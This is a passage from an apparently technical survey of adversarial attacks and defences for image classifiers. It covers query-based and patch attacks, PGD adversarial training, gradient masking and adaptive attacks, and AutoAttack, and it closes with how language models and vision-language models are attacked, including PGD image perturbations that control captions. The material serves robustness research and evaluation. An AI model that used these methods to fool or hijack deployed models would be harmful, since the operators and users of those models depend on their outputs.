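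On ResNet-50, its median squared L2 change was about half that of the Carlini-Wagner attack. But it used about 1.2 million queries per image, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 16,000 forward passes and as many backward passes. An attacker can stop much earlier if the change only needs to be imperceptible.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) makes better use of each label. It first finds a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between the altered image and the original. It then queries many slightly perturbed copies of that point. To estimate which direction leads away from the correct class, it averages the perturbations, counting those that give the wrong label as positive and the rest as negative. It takes a step in that direction and returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original. The table gives the median L2 change for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, using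 100 ImageNet images.

| Queries | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJumpAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 |

Targeted attacks remained much harder, with a median change of 10.95 after 20,000 queries. *ADBA* (2024) saves further queries by comparing two directions without locating the boundary exactly. It looks for a distance at which one direction changes the label and the other does not, and keeps the one that does.

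### Searching for a patch by queries

Random search also suits patch attacks, which are confined to one small region of the image. The attacker must choose the patch's content and its position, and the position has no gradient to follow because it changes in whole pixels. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses random search for both. Each step either moves the patch to a nearby position or recolours part of it, and the search keeps the change if the loss falls.

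The attacks targeted 500 ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels, and the query figures include failed attacks. The white-box attack used gradients to optimise the patch's content.

| Patch and goal | Network | Success by queries | Median queries | White-box success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20, any wrong label | VGG | 87.8% | 429 | 98.3% |
| 20 × 20, any wrong label | ResNet | 79.5% | 438 | 82.2% |
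| 40 × 40, random target | VGG | 72.7% | 14,407 | 99.4% |
| 40 × 40, random target | ResNet | 55.6% | 34,775 | 94.8% |

A 20 by 20 patch covers 0.8% of the image. Hiding the gradients made almost no difference to untargeted attacks on ResNet, but it protected many images from targeted attacks limited to 50,000 queries.

An attacker can also use one set of queries to attack many images. Croce and colleagues used 100,000 queries to design a single 50 by 50 patch meant to produce a chosen label on any photograph, at any position. On VGG it succeeded 70.8% of the time on average. Patches made on a ResNet substitute with a standard white-box method transferred only 3.3% of the time, so a defender who considered only transfer attacks would have badly underestimated the risk in this case.

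When the attacker could instead change any 50 pixels, VGG's error rate was 98.2% under the query attack and 87.0% under the best white-box attack in the comparison. Gradients are not a reliable way to choose which pixels to change. *STROKE* (2026) applies a similar search to painted strokes and also uses one query per proposal.

### What hiding the model achieves

Hiding parameters, gradients or scores makes an attack harder but does not correct the model's errors. Adding random noise to the scores has the same limitation, because an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers. Averaging N answers makes the noise √N times smaller, so 100 repetitions remove nine-tenths of it. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) make this objection to noise-based defences in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* and propose distorting the scores systematically instead.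 Their defence returns probabilities whose slopes point the attacker away from the most damaging direction, while limiting the total distortion and never changing the top label.

Their analysis shows that an attacker who estimates gradients needs more steps, but it doesn't show that the attack must fail. Because the top label stays the same, a label-only attack such as HopSkipJumpAttack receives the same answers as before.

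Query limits also protect a model less than they appear to, because an attacker can prepare most of the attack on substitute models. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes a growing group of attacks that learn from substitute or generative models in advance and use queries only to adapt the result. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports an early example, which used 20 substitute models and an L∞ budget of 12/255 to change Google Cloud Vision's top label on 91 of 100 images. It averaged 2.9 queries per image, so a limit strict enough to stop it would also block ordinary customers.

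## PGD and adversarial training

Adversarial training is meant to correct a model's errors rather than hide its details. The version that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 used FGSM examples and gave little protection against attacks that take many steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks against a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), and derived both the attack and the training method from a single optimisation problem. Most of the best-performing defences against small input changes still use their method in some form.

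### One problem for attacker and defender

Write θ for the network's parameters and J(θ, x, y) for its loss on an image x with correct label y. The defender wants to solve

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max J(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner part, in square brackets, is the fixed-budget attack, which searches for the allowed change to one image that raises the loss most, with the parameters held fixed. The outer part is training, which searches for parameters that make this worst loss small on average. Problems of this min-max form go back to the work of the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s.

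If the inner maximum, the highest cross-entropy that any allowed change to an image can produce, is below log 2 (about 0.69), the correct class always keeps more than half the probability, so no attack within the budget can change the predicted label. But nobody can compute the true maximum for a large network.

FGSM approximates the inner maximisation in one step. It replaces the loss with its linear approximation at x and maximises that exactly.

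### How PGD works

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already repeated FGSM in small steps in 2016. PGD as Mądry and colleagues used it also begins at a random point:

1. Choose a random starting image within the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back into the perturbation set, which means replacing it with the nearest image in the set.
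4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. If there is time, restart from other random points and keep the image with the highest loss.

With Π for the projection, one round of steps 2 and 3 is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Under an L∞ budget, projection clips each value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. Under an L2 budget, projection scales any change longer than ε down to length ε. For example, when ε is 0.1, a change of (0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2, becomes (0.06, 0.08).

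Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 0.5, and changing them by a and b raises the loss by 4a − b + 20ab. Let ε be 0.1 and α be 0.08. The gradient is (4 + 20b, −1 + 20a), so the best direction to move the second pixel depends on the first pixel's value. PGD starts at a random point, here (0.54, 0.48).

| Step | Gradient | After the step | After projection | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
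| 1 | (3.6, −0.2) | (0.62, 0.40) | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.30 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (0.68, 0.48) | (0.60, 0.48) | 0.38 |

Both steps push the first pixel past its limit of 0.60, and the projection brings it back to 0.60. The second pixel goes down in step 1 and up in step 2 because the gradient has changed sign. Two further steps take the image to (0.60, 0.60), where the rise is 0.50, the highest in the set. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, so it stops at (0.60, 0.40), where the rise is 0.30.

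### Do different starting points lead to the same loss?

The loss of a deep network has many local maxima within the perturbation set, and PGD can stop at any of them. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses fell within a narrow range with no extreme outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

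The runs ended at different images, which were about as far apart as random points in the set. The changes that produced them were nearly perpendicular to each other. Along a straight line between two of these images, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its level at a random point. An image evidently has many adversarial examples with similarly high loss, and PGD needs to find only one of them.

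From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a "first-order" attacker, who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will not find much higher losses than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD would also resist all other first-order attackers. They compared this with cryptography, where a system counts as secure if it withstands every attacker with a realistic amount of computing power.

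Mądry and colleagues noted that the conjecture doesn't rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss. If PGD reaches such a maximum from one start in a million, 100,000 starts will miss it about 90% of the time. An attacker may also use a method that doesn't rely on gradients, such as Square Attack. Finally, clustered losses are informative only if the gradients are informative. On a distilled network whose gradients round to zero, PGD would hardly move from any starting point, so the losses would cluster even though PGD had missed the adversarial examples.

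Restarts made some difference even on the networks of 2017, because small differences in loss matter when an image is close to the decision boundary. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, 40-step PGD left 93.2% accuracy with one start and 90.4% with 20 restarts.

### The training loop and Danskin's theorem

To train a network on the min-max problem, the defender runs the attack inside the loop:

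1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the current parameters, from one random start.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, using the altered images.
4. Update the parameters, discard the altered images and take the next batch.

Mądry and colleagues trained only on the altered images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the losses on clean and altered images. Mądry and colleagues didn't use restarts, because each image got a new random start each time it came up again.

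Step 3 holds δ fixed when computing the gradient, even though the worst δ changes with the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this. Under certain conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient computed with δ fixed at its worst value. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ between −1 and 1, and the loss is 2θδ − δ² for δ in the same range. The worst δ is θ itself, so the worst-case loss is θ² and its slope is 2θ. Holding δ fixed gives a slope of 2δ, which equals 2θ because δ = θ.

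Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly. The theorem requires a loss with continuous gradients, but common network parts such as ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, have a kink. Mądry and colleagues argued that training almost never lands exactly on a kink. The theorem also requires the true maximum, and PGD finds only a local one. They argued that this local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller part of the perturbation set, so the update at least lowers the worst loss there, though the loss may still rise elsewhere in the set.

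Ties cause a further problem, which the paper's appendix does not address. The simple form of the theorem holds when there is a single worst change. If two changes are equally bad, a step that lowers the loss for one may raise it for the other. For example, if one change gives a loss of θ and another gives −θ, the two tie at θ = 0, and moving θ in either direction makes the worst case worse. The evidence for the training loop is therefore empirical. The loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training.

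### Network size, and why FGSM training fails

Robust classification should need a larger network than ordinary classification, because a boundary that keeps clear of a small box around each point has to bend much more than one that only separates two sets of points. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network, with 2 filters in its first layer and 4 in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks could learn the digits well from clean images, but when trained against PGD they learned to give every image the same label. Larger networks learned to resist the attack.

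On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard residual network with a version ten times as wide. The table gives accuracy at ε = 8/255.

| Network and training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard, FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard, PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
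| Wide, FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

With PGD training, the extra width raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but accuracy under PGD by only 2.1. At this scale, then, a wider network mostly reduced the amount of clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

The networks trained on FGSM examples were more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, but PGD fooled them every time. FGSM uses the correct label to compute a single, predictable change to each image. A network can learn to recognise these changes and infer the label from them without becoming any more robust, which is known as label leaking. At a small budget, the loss is often close to linear across the perturbation set, so FGSM and PGD find similar images and FGSM is a reasonable attack to train against. At larger budgets, FGSM's single step misses high-loss images that PGD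 finds.

### The results of 2017

Mądry and colleagues tested their two main networks with several attacks. "Carlini-Wagner loss" means PGD with the logit margin in place of cross-entropy. The transfer row gives the most damaging attack they generated using a different network.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, one start | 93.2% (40 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
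| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| Transfer | 95.4% | 64.2% |

For comparison, FGSM alone had reduced an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. On CIFAR-10, transfer attacks made the defended network look far more robust than it was, especially when they came from an undefended network. PGD examples made on an undefended copy left the defended network with 86.0% accuracy, almost its clean score.

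The MNIST result is due in large part to the dataset itself. Mądry and colleagues found that the trained network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters output zero for any pixel below a threshold. Since nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or background, a threshold between the two can completely remove a change of 0.3 to the background. Photographs have no such gap between light and dark. Thresholds are also not sufficient on their own. When the team built the same features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, those networks failed on every test image.

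### What raised robust accuracy afterwards

One line of work changed the loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided the error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of images that the model misclassifies without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within the budget of a decision boundary. If a model gets 10 of 100 images wrong, and an allowed change can flip another 30, its natural error is 10%, its boundary error is 30% and its robust error is 40%. Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

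J(θ, x, y) + β · max KL( F(x), F(x') )

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are. The first term, the ordinary loss on the clean image, keeps natural error down. The second penalises any allowed change to the image that alters the model's output, whatever the correct label is, and the constant β sets the balance between the two terms.

The second term needs no label, so TRADES can also use unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with unlabelled images, using an ordinary model to supply the missing labels. Extra data matters because adversarial training overfits badly. In an experiment in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a network's accuracy on attacked test images peaked just after the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100, and then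 fell as training continued.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks later progress by scoring models under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of white-box and black-box attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a 2019 model by Carmon and co-authors that used unlabelled images scores 59.53%. Zekai Wang and co-authors reached 70.69% in 2023 with up to 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model.

Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), measured how much the synthetic images contribute. They trained the same vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares, on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. With only real CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was 56.85% under 40-step PGD and 77.16% on clean images. With 90% synthetic images, the figures rose to 73.77% and 94.40%. Synthetic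 images alone gave nearly the same results, 73.56% and 94.41%. Transformers need more data than convolutional networks, so they probably gain more from the synthetic images.

Longer training and a larger model raised robust accuracy by a few more points. In the same study, the smaller transformer scored 71.31% under AutoAttack after 2,000 passes through the data and 72.52% after 6,000. A larger one reached 74.97% after 10,000 passes, with 95.76% clean accuracy. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy peaked at β = 3 and then fell.

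### The limits of scale

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this could go. They trained convolutional networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the loss to

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and E is a floor that no amount of scale removes. Better synthetic images lower both B and E. Using the fitted formula to divide their computing budget between model and data, they trained a network on 300 million images and reached 73.71% under AutoAttack.

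The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best model used. They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled this model, and estimated that human accuracy on attacked images is also about 90%. In the remaining tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. For example, an image labelled "horse" might look more like another animal. The human study was small, but it points to a fault in the threat model. At 8/255 on images of 32 by 32 pixels, the perturbation set includes some images whose correct label has changed, so even a perfect classifier would score below 100% on this test.

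### The best scores in 2025 and 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) recorded the RobustBench standings in July 2026. The top CIFAR-10 model had 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.6% clean accuracy. The top ImageNet model had 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 78.80% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy was only 44.78%. The newest entries were from 2024, so the leaderboard probably understates the current state of research.

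All three leading models use *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), a method applied after adversarial training. When a value in one of the network's channels is close to that channel's average over the training set, MeanSparse replaces it with the average. This removes small variations that carry little information about the label but that an attacker can exploit. The method raised the CIFAR-10 score of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.71% to 75.28%, and the previous ImageNet record from 59.56% to 62.12%. These gains call for some caution, because the replacement also sets the gradient to zero near the average, and defences that block gradients have often seemed stronger than they were. AutoAttack gives some protection against this mistake because it includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

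*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a higher ImageNet score that is not in those standings. Its transformer, with a billion parameters and trained on more than a billion captioned web images, reached 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, with 83.9% clean accuracy. Bunzel found that 29 of the 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench used no additional data, so much of the gap may come from the data rather than from a better method.

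Diffusion models may be useful for more than generating synthetic images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also aligns the classifier's internal representations with those of a diffusion model during training, and reports consistent improvements on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Its CIFAR-10 experiments used smaller networks than the current record holder.

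### The cost in accuracy and computation

Adversarially trained models make more mistakes on ordinary images. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture, where published figures existed. The average loss in clean accuracy was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. It was 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 under the milder L2 budget of 0.5. Some of the robust models had extra training data that their ordinary counterparts lacked, so the true loss may be higher. The top robust models trailed the best ordinary classifiers of any design by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet.

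Robust models have come to lose less ordinary accuracy over time, partly through hybrids. MixedNUTS, by Bai and co-authors, combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and comes within 4.3 points of the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, the smallest gap of any model on that list.

Each PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated that training with a 10-step attack takes about nine times as much computation per iteration, and Wang and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times for adversarial training in general.

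To reduce the computation needed to train a billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues did most of the training on shrunken images with two-step attacks, then finished with a short period at higher resolution with three-step attacks. In a test on a smaller transformer, they used one-step attacks in the first stage. Halving the width and height of the images in that stage reduced computation by three quarters and robust accuracy by only 2 points, from 54.5% to 52.5%. FGSM training had failed in 2017, but one-step attacks worked in the first stage here because the perturbation budget was half as large and the three-step attacks at the end could correct remaining weaknesses. When the final stage also used one-step attacks, robust accuracy was 50.6%.

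### Other norms and other budgets

Adversarial training lowers the loss inside one perturbation set and does not directly constrain the loss outside it. The sets for different norms overlap only partly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an L∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change all of them by that amount, which gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.74. This exceeds the budget of an L2 attacker limited to 0.5, but that attacker can change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the L∞ limit. An adversarial patch, whose pixels may take any value, is even further from the perturbations used in L∞ training.

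The same holds exactly for a linear classifier, whose score an L∞ attacker can shift by up to ε‖w‖₁ and an L2 attacker by up to ε‖w‖₂. A classifier that relies on a single pixel with weight 1 has an L1 norm of 1, as does one that relies on 100 pixels with weight 0.01 each. The two are therefore equally vulnerable to an L∞ attack, and training against L∞ attacks gives no reason to prefer either. But their L2 norms are 1 and 0.1, so an L2 attacker can shift the single-pixel classifier's score ten times as far.

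In practice, some robustness carries over to other norms. Wang and colleagues trained their largest model only against L∞ attacks, and it kept 70.4% accuracy under an L2 budget of 2 and 46.7% under an L1 budget of 75. Those figures were 14.2 and 12.9 points above the previous best for L∞-trained models. The network's design also affects robustness. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found a significant effect from replacing a transformer's first layer, which cuts the image into squares, with a few convolutional layers.

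The 2017 MNIST network kept good accuracy against PGD even at an L2 budget of 4.5, where the changes could confuse a person. Its robustness seemed to carry over to L2 attacks, but the accuracy may be due more to a weakness in the attack than to the network. The network's threshold filters give a gradient of zero for dark pixels, so PGD could not use the gradient to find which of them to brighten.

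Training for several norms at once is possible but difficult. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) notes that a model first trained against L∞ attacks and then adjusted for L1 can lose some of its L∞ robustness. Separate scores for each norm can also hide poor combined robustness. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) uses union accuracy, the share of images that withstand attacks under every norm considered. A model that resists L∞ attacks on half of its images and L2 attacks on half has a union accuracy of 50% if the two halves are the same images and zero if they don't overlap.

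Robustness is also specific to the perturbation budget. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed the 0.3 used in training, as one would expect of a defence built on thresholds. Large models degrade more gradually. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of Wang and colleagues' image encoders inside LLaVA, a model that describes pictures and answers questions about them. With the largest encoder, LLaVA's score for captioning photographs was 108.4 without an attack, 95.5 at 4/255 and 72.2 at 8/255. With an ordinary encoder, the score was 121.3 without an attack, 12.9 at 4/255 and 6.3 at 8/255.

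## How attacks are used to test a defence

Robust accuracy depends on the attack as much as on the model. A common reason attacks miss adversarial examples is gradient masking, the hiding of useful gradients, which made defensive distillation look robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) traced gradient masking to three usual sources: non-differentiable steps, randomness, and long computations in which gradients vanish or explode. They developed ways to attack each.

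### Non-differentiable steps

Some defences first pass the image through a function whose output changes in jumps. Suppose a defence rounds a pixel value to the nearest 0.1, and the classifier's score is 10 times the result. A pixel at 0.42 is rounded to 0.4, which gives a score of 4. Changing the pixel by 0.001 does not affect the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. But changing it to 0.46 raises the score to 5. The gradient measures only how the score changes very close to 0.42, so PGD cannot use it to find the jump at 0.45.

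Athalye and colleagues got past such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but during backpropagation replaces the jumping function with a smooth one of similar shape. In the example, the replacement can simply return its input. The gradient is then 10, which correctly points upwards. Gradients found this way are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations.

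Thermometer encoding, one of the defences tested with BPDA, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a published accuracy under attack of 80% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The designers had trained the network against a weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist the images that BPDA finds.

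### Randomness

Other defences randomly resize the image or switch off random neurons each time they classify. A gradient computed on one run reflects only that run's random choices, so an attack may fail just because the gradient was noisy. Attackers can address this with expectation over transformation (EOT), averaging the gradient over many runs and following the averaged direction.

One such defence randomly resized and padded ImageNet images. Its designers attacked it using a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Using EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0% at ε = 0.031, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong 10 times out of 10.

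### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive steps. If a defence runs a loop of 200 steps before classifying and each step has a derivative of 0.5, the product is about 10⁻⁶⁰, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. If each derivative is 2, the product is about 10⁶⁰, which is too large to store in that format. Neither outcome shows that the label is stable, because a slightly larger change to the image may change the loop's result.

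PixelDefend replaces each image with a nearby one that a generative model rates as more probable. BPDA reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the published 46% to 9%. Another way to attack such defences is a change of variables that restricts the search to images the defence would leave unchanged. Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, which replaces a digit with the closest image its generator can produce. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would not alter. The actual defence did alter them, so they fell back on BPDA, which succeeded only 45% of the time.

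### Nine defences in 2018

These cases come from a survey of papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Athalye and colleagues attacked all nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, staying within the limits each defence's designers had stated. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The new attacks partially defeated one of these, Defense-GAN, and completely defeated the other six, leaving them with accuracies between 0% and 9% when tested without any adversarial training their designers had added. The remaining two defences were PGD training, by Mądry and colleagues, and a variant of it, and the published claims for both held up.

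### Thirteen defences in 2020

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it faces. Almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined whether the better-tested defences were robust. They attacked thirteen from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them, using only well-known tools. The original tests had often reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence. The team chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not give a failure rate for the whole field.

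One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image switch different units on and off and the loss changes abruptly. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained version on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each of 100 steps. Their attack takes about two million gradient computations per image, but Athalye and colleagues had already argued that making an attack slower does not make a model more robust.

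Another defence failed because its designers had tested it with the wrong loss. It added random noise to an input and flagged the input if the logits shifted unusually. Its claimed detection rate was 71.4%. PGD tends to produce images with abnormally high confidence, while the Carlini-Wagner attack produces images abnormally close to the decision boundary, and the defence could detect both. Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to match an input's logits to those of an ordinary image from another class. The defence detected only 17% of the resulting images, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

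A third defence, built on a generative model with random sampling, misclassified 5% to 10% of ordinary test images on each run. An attacker could resubmit the same image until the defence misclassified it.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### AutoAttack

A standard test that needs no tuning can still catch many weak defences. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) built one called AutoAttack from four attacks with fixed settings.

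| Component | Descends from | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD | adjusts its own step size |
| APGD with a logit-ratio loss | PGD and the Carlini-Wagner margin | ignores the scale of the logits |
| FAB | smallest-change search in the style of DeepFool | aims at one chosen class at a time |
| Square Attack | query-based random search | uses no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries |

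APGD, or Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole perturbation set. At fixed checkpoints, the first after 22 iterations in a run of 100, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. It then resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. Ordinary PGD keeps the same step size throughout, and in Croce and Hein's tests its loss often levelled off too low.

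The second version of APGD changes the loss. For an untargeted attack, the logit-ratio loss is

−( Z(x)ᵧ − max{Z(x)ᵢ : i ≠ y} ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ )

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. With logits of 5, 4 and 2 and the first class correct, the loss is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 2) = −1/3. Multiplying every logit by 100, much as distillation does, leaves it at −1/3, whereas the gradient of the cross-entropy would vanish. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and tries nine wrong classes. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD left 79.67% accuracy with cross-entropy and 41.16% with the logit-ratio loss.

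FAB, like DeepFool, treats the decision boundary as locally flat and looks for the nearest point across it. FAB and Square Attack can succeed on images where both versions of APGD fail. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them, and the remaining model differed by 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8 of those. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. AutoAttack also reduced the accuracy in all nine tests on randomised defences, by more than 10 points in seven. It averaged over the randomness in three of these tests but not in the other six, where the randomness had little influence.

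Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, but it should not be the only one, because a tailored attack can lower accuracy further. The k-winners-take-all network they tested had a published accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. A tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.16% at almost the same budget, although the two networks may not have been identical. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench lists the best known accuracy for each model alongside its AutoAttack score.

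### Warning signs in a table of results

Some results are impossible if every attack is working properly, so an evaluator can spot a faulty test without designing a new attack. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails to bring accuracy to zero.
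- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient search misses.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Carlini and colleagues added that doubling the number of steps should not change the result much. If it does, the attack stopped too early.

The following invented results are for two networks that sort images into ten equally common classes.

| Attack | ε | Network A | Network B |
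|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 87% |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 58% | 56% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 8/255 | 71% | 46% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 65% | 46% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 16/255 | 72% | 15% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 0.5 | 62% | 0% |
| Square Attack | 8/255 | 49% | 53% |
| 10,000 random changes per image | 8/255 | 68% | 84% |

Network A shows every sign that PGD is overstating its robustness. FGSM, Square Attack and even random changes beat 50-step PGD. Adding more steps still makes PGD more successful, but doubling the budget to 16/255 doesn't. The 62% accuracy measured at ε = 0.5 can't be the true robust accuracy, because an attacker with that budget can turn any picture into the same solid grey. The network has to give all the grey pictures the same label, which is right for only 10% of them.

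A's robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore at most 49%, so the 71% measured under PGD is far too high to use as an estimate. The true figure may be much lower than 49%, because FGSM fools the network on 32% of the images and Square Attack on 41%. If they succeed on different images, the network classifies only 17% correctly under both attacks.

Network B shows none of the signs, which makes 46% more believable but doesn't prove it. Carlini and colleagues warned that a useless defence could pass every check on their list, and that some of the strongest defences failed at least one. In Croce and Hein's tests, for instance, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept 90.57% accuracy under APGD and 88.56% under Square Attack. The network's threshold filters, which block some gradients, probably explain the difference, but its robustness was mostly real.

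### Evaluation since the move to language models

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that even robustness to small, norm-bounded changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and that large language models are harder still to test. Wrong labels are easy to count, but deciding whether a text is harmful takes judgement, which researchers often leave to another language model. That model may count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack. Gradients are also a poor guide to changing text, because text consists of separate symbols. People still find stronger attacks by hand than automated searches do, so evaluators have no equivalent of PGD for estimating the worst case.

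They also consider the objection that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. They reply that this may be progress on typical failures, while worst-case security has barely improved. The argument is persuasive for text, but many language models now also accept images, and the older attacks work well on those.

### Attacks on open vision-language models

A vision-language model writes a reply to a picture and a text prompt. Many open models, such as LLaVA, use an image encoder to convert the picture into a form that a language model can process. An attacker can compute gradients through both parts, so PGD needs little adaptation. It changes the picture within an L∞ budget to make the correct caption or answer less probable. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2023) applied such attacks to OpenFlamingo, an early open model, and found that a budget of only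 1/255 was enough to control its captions.

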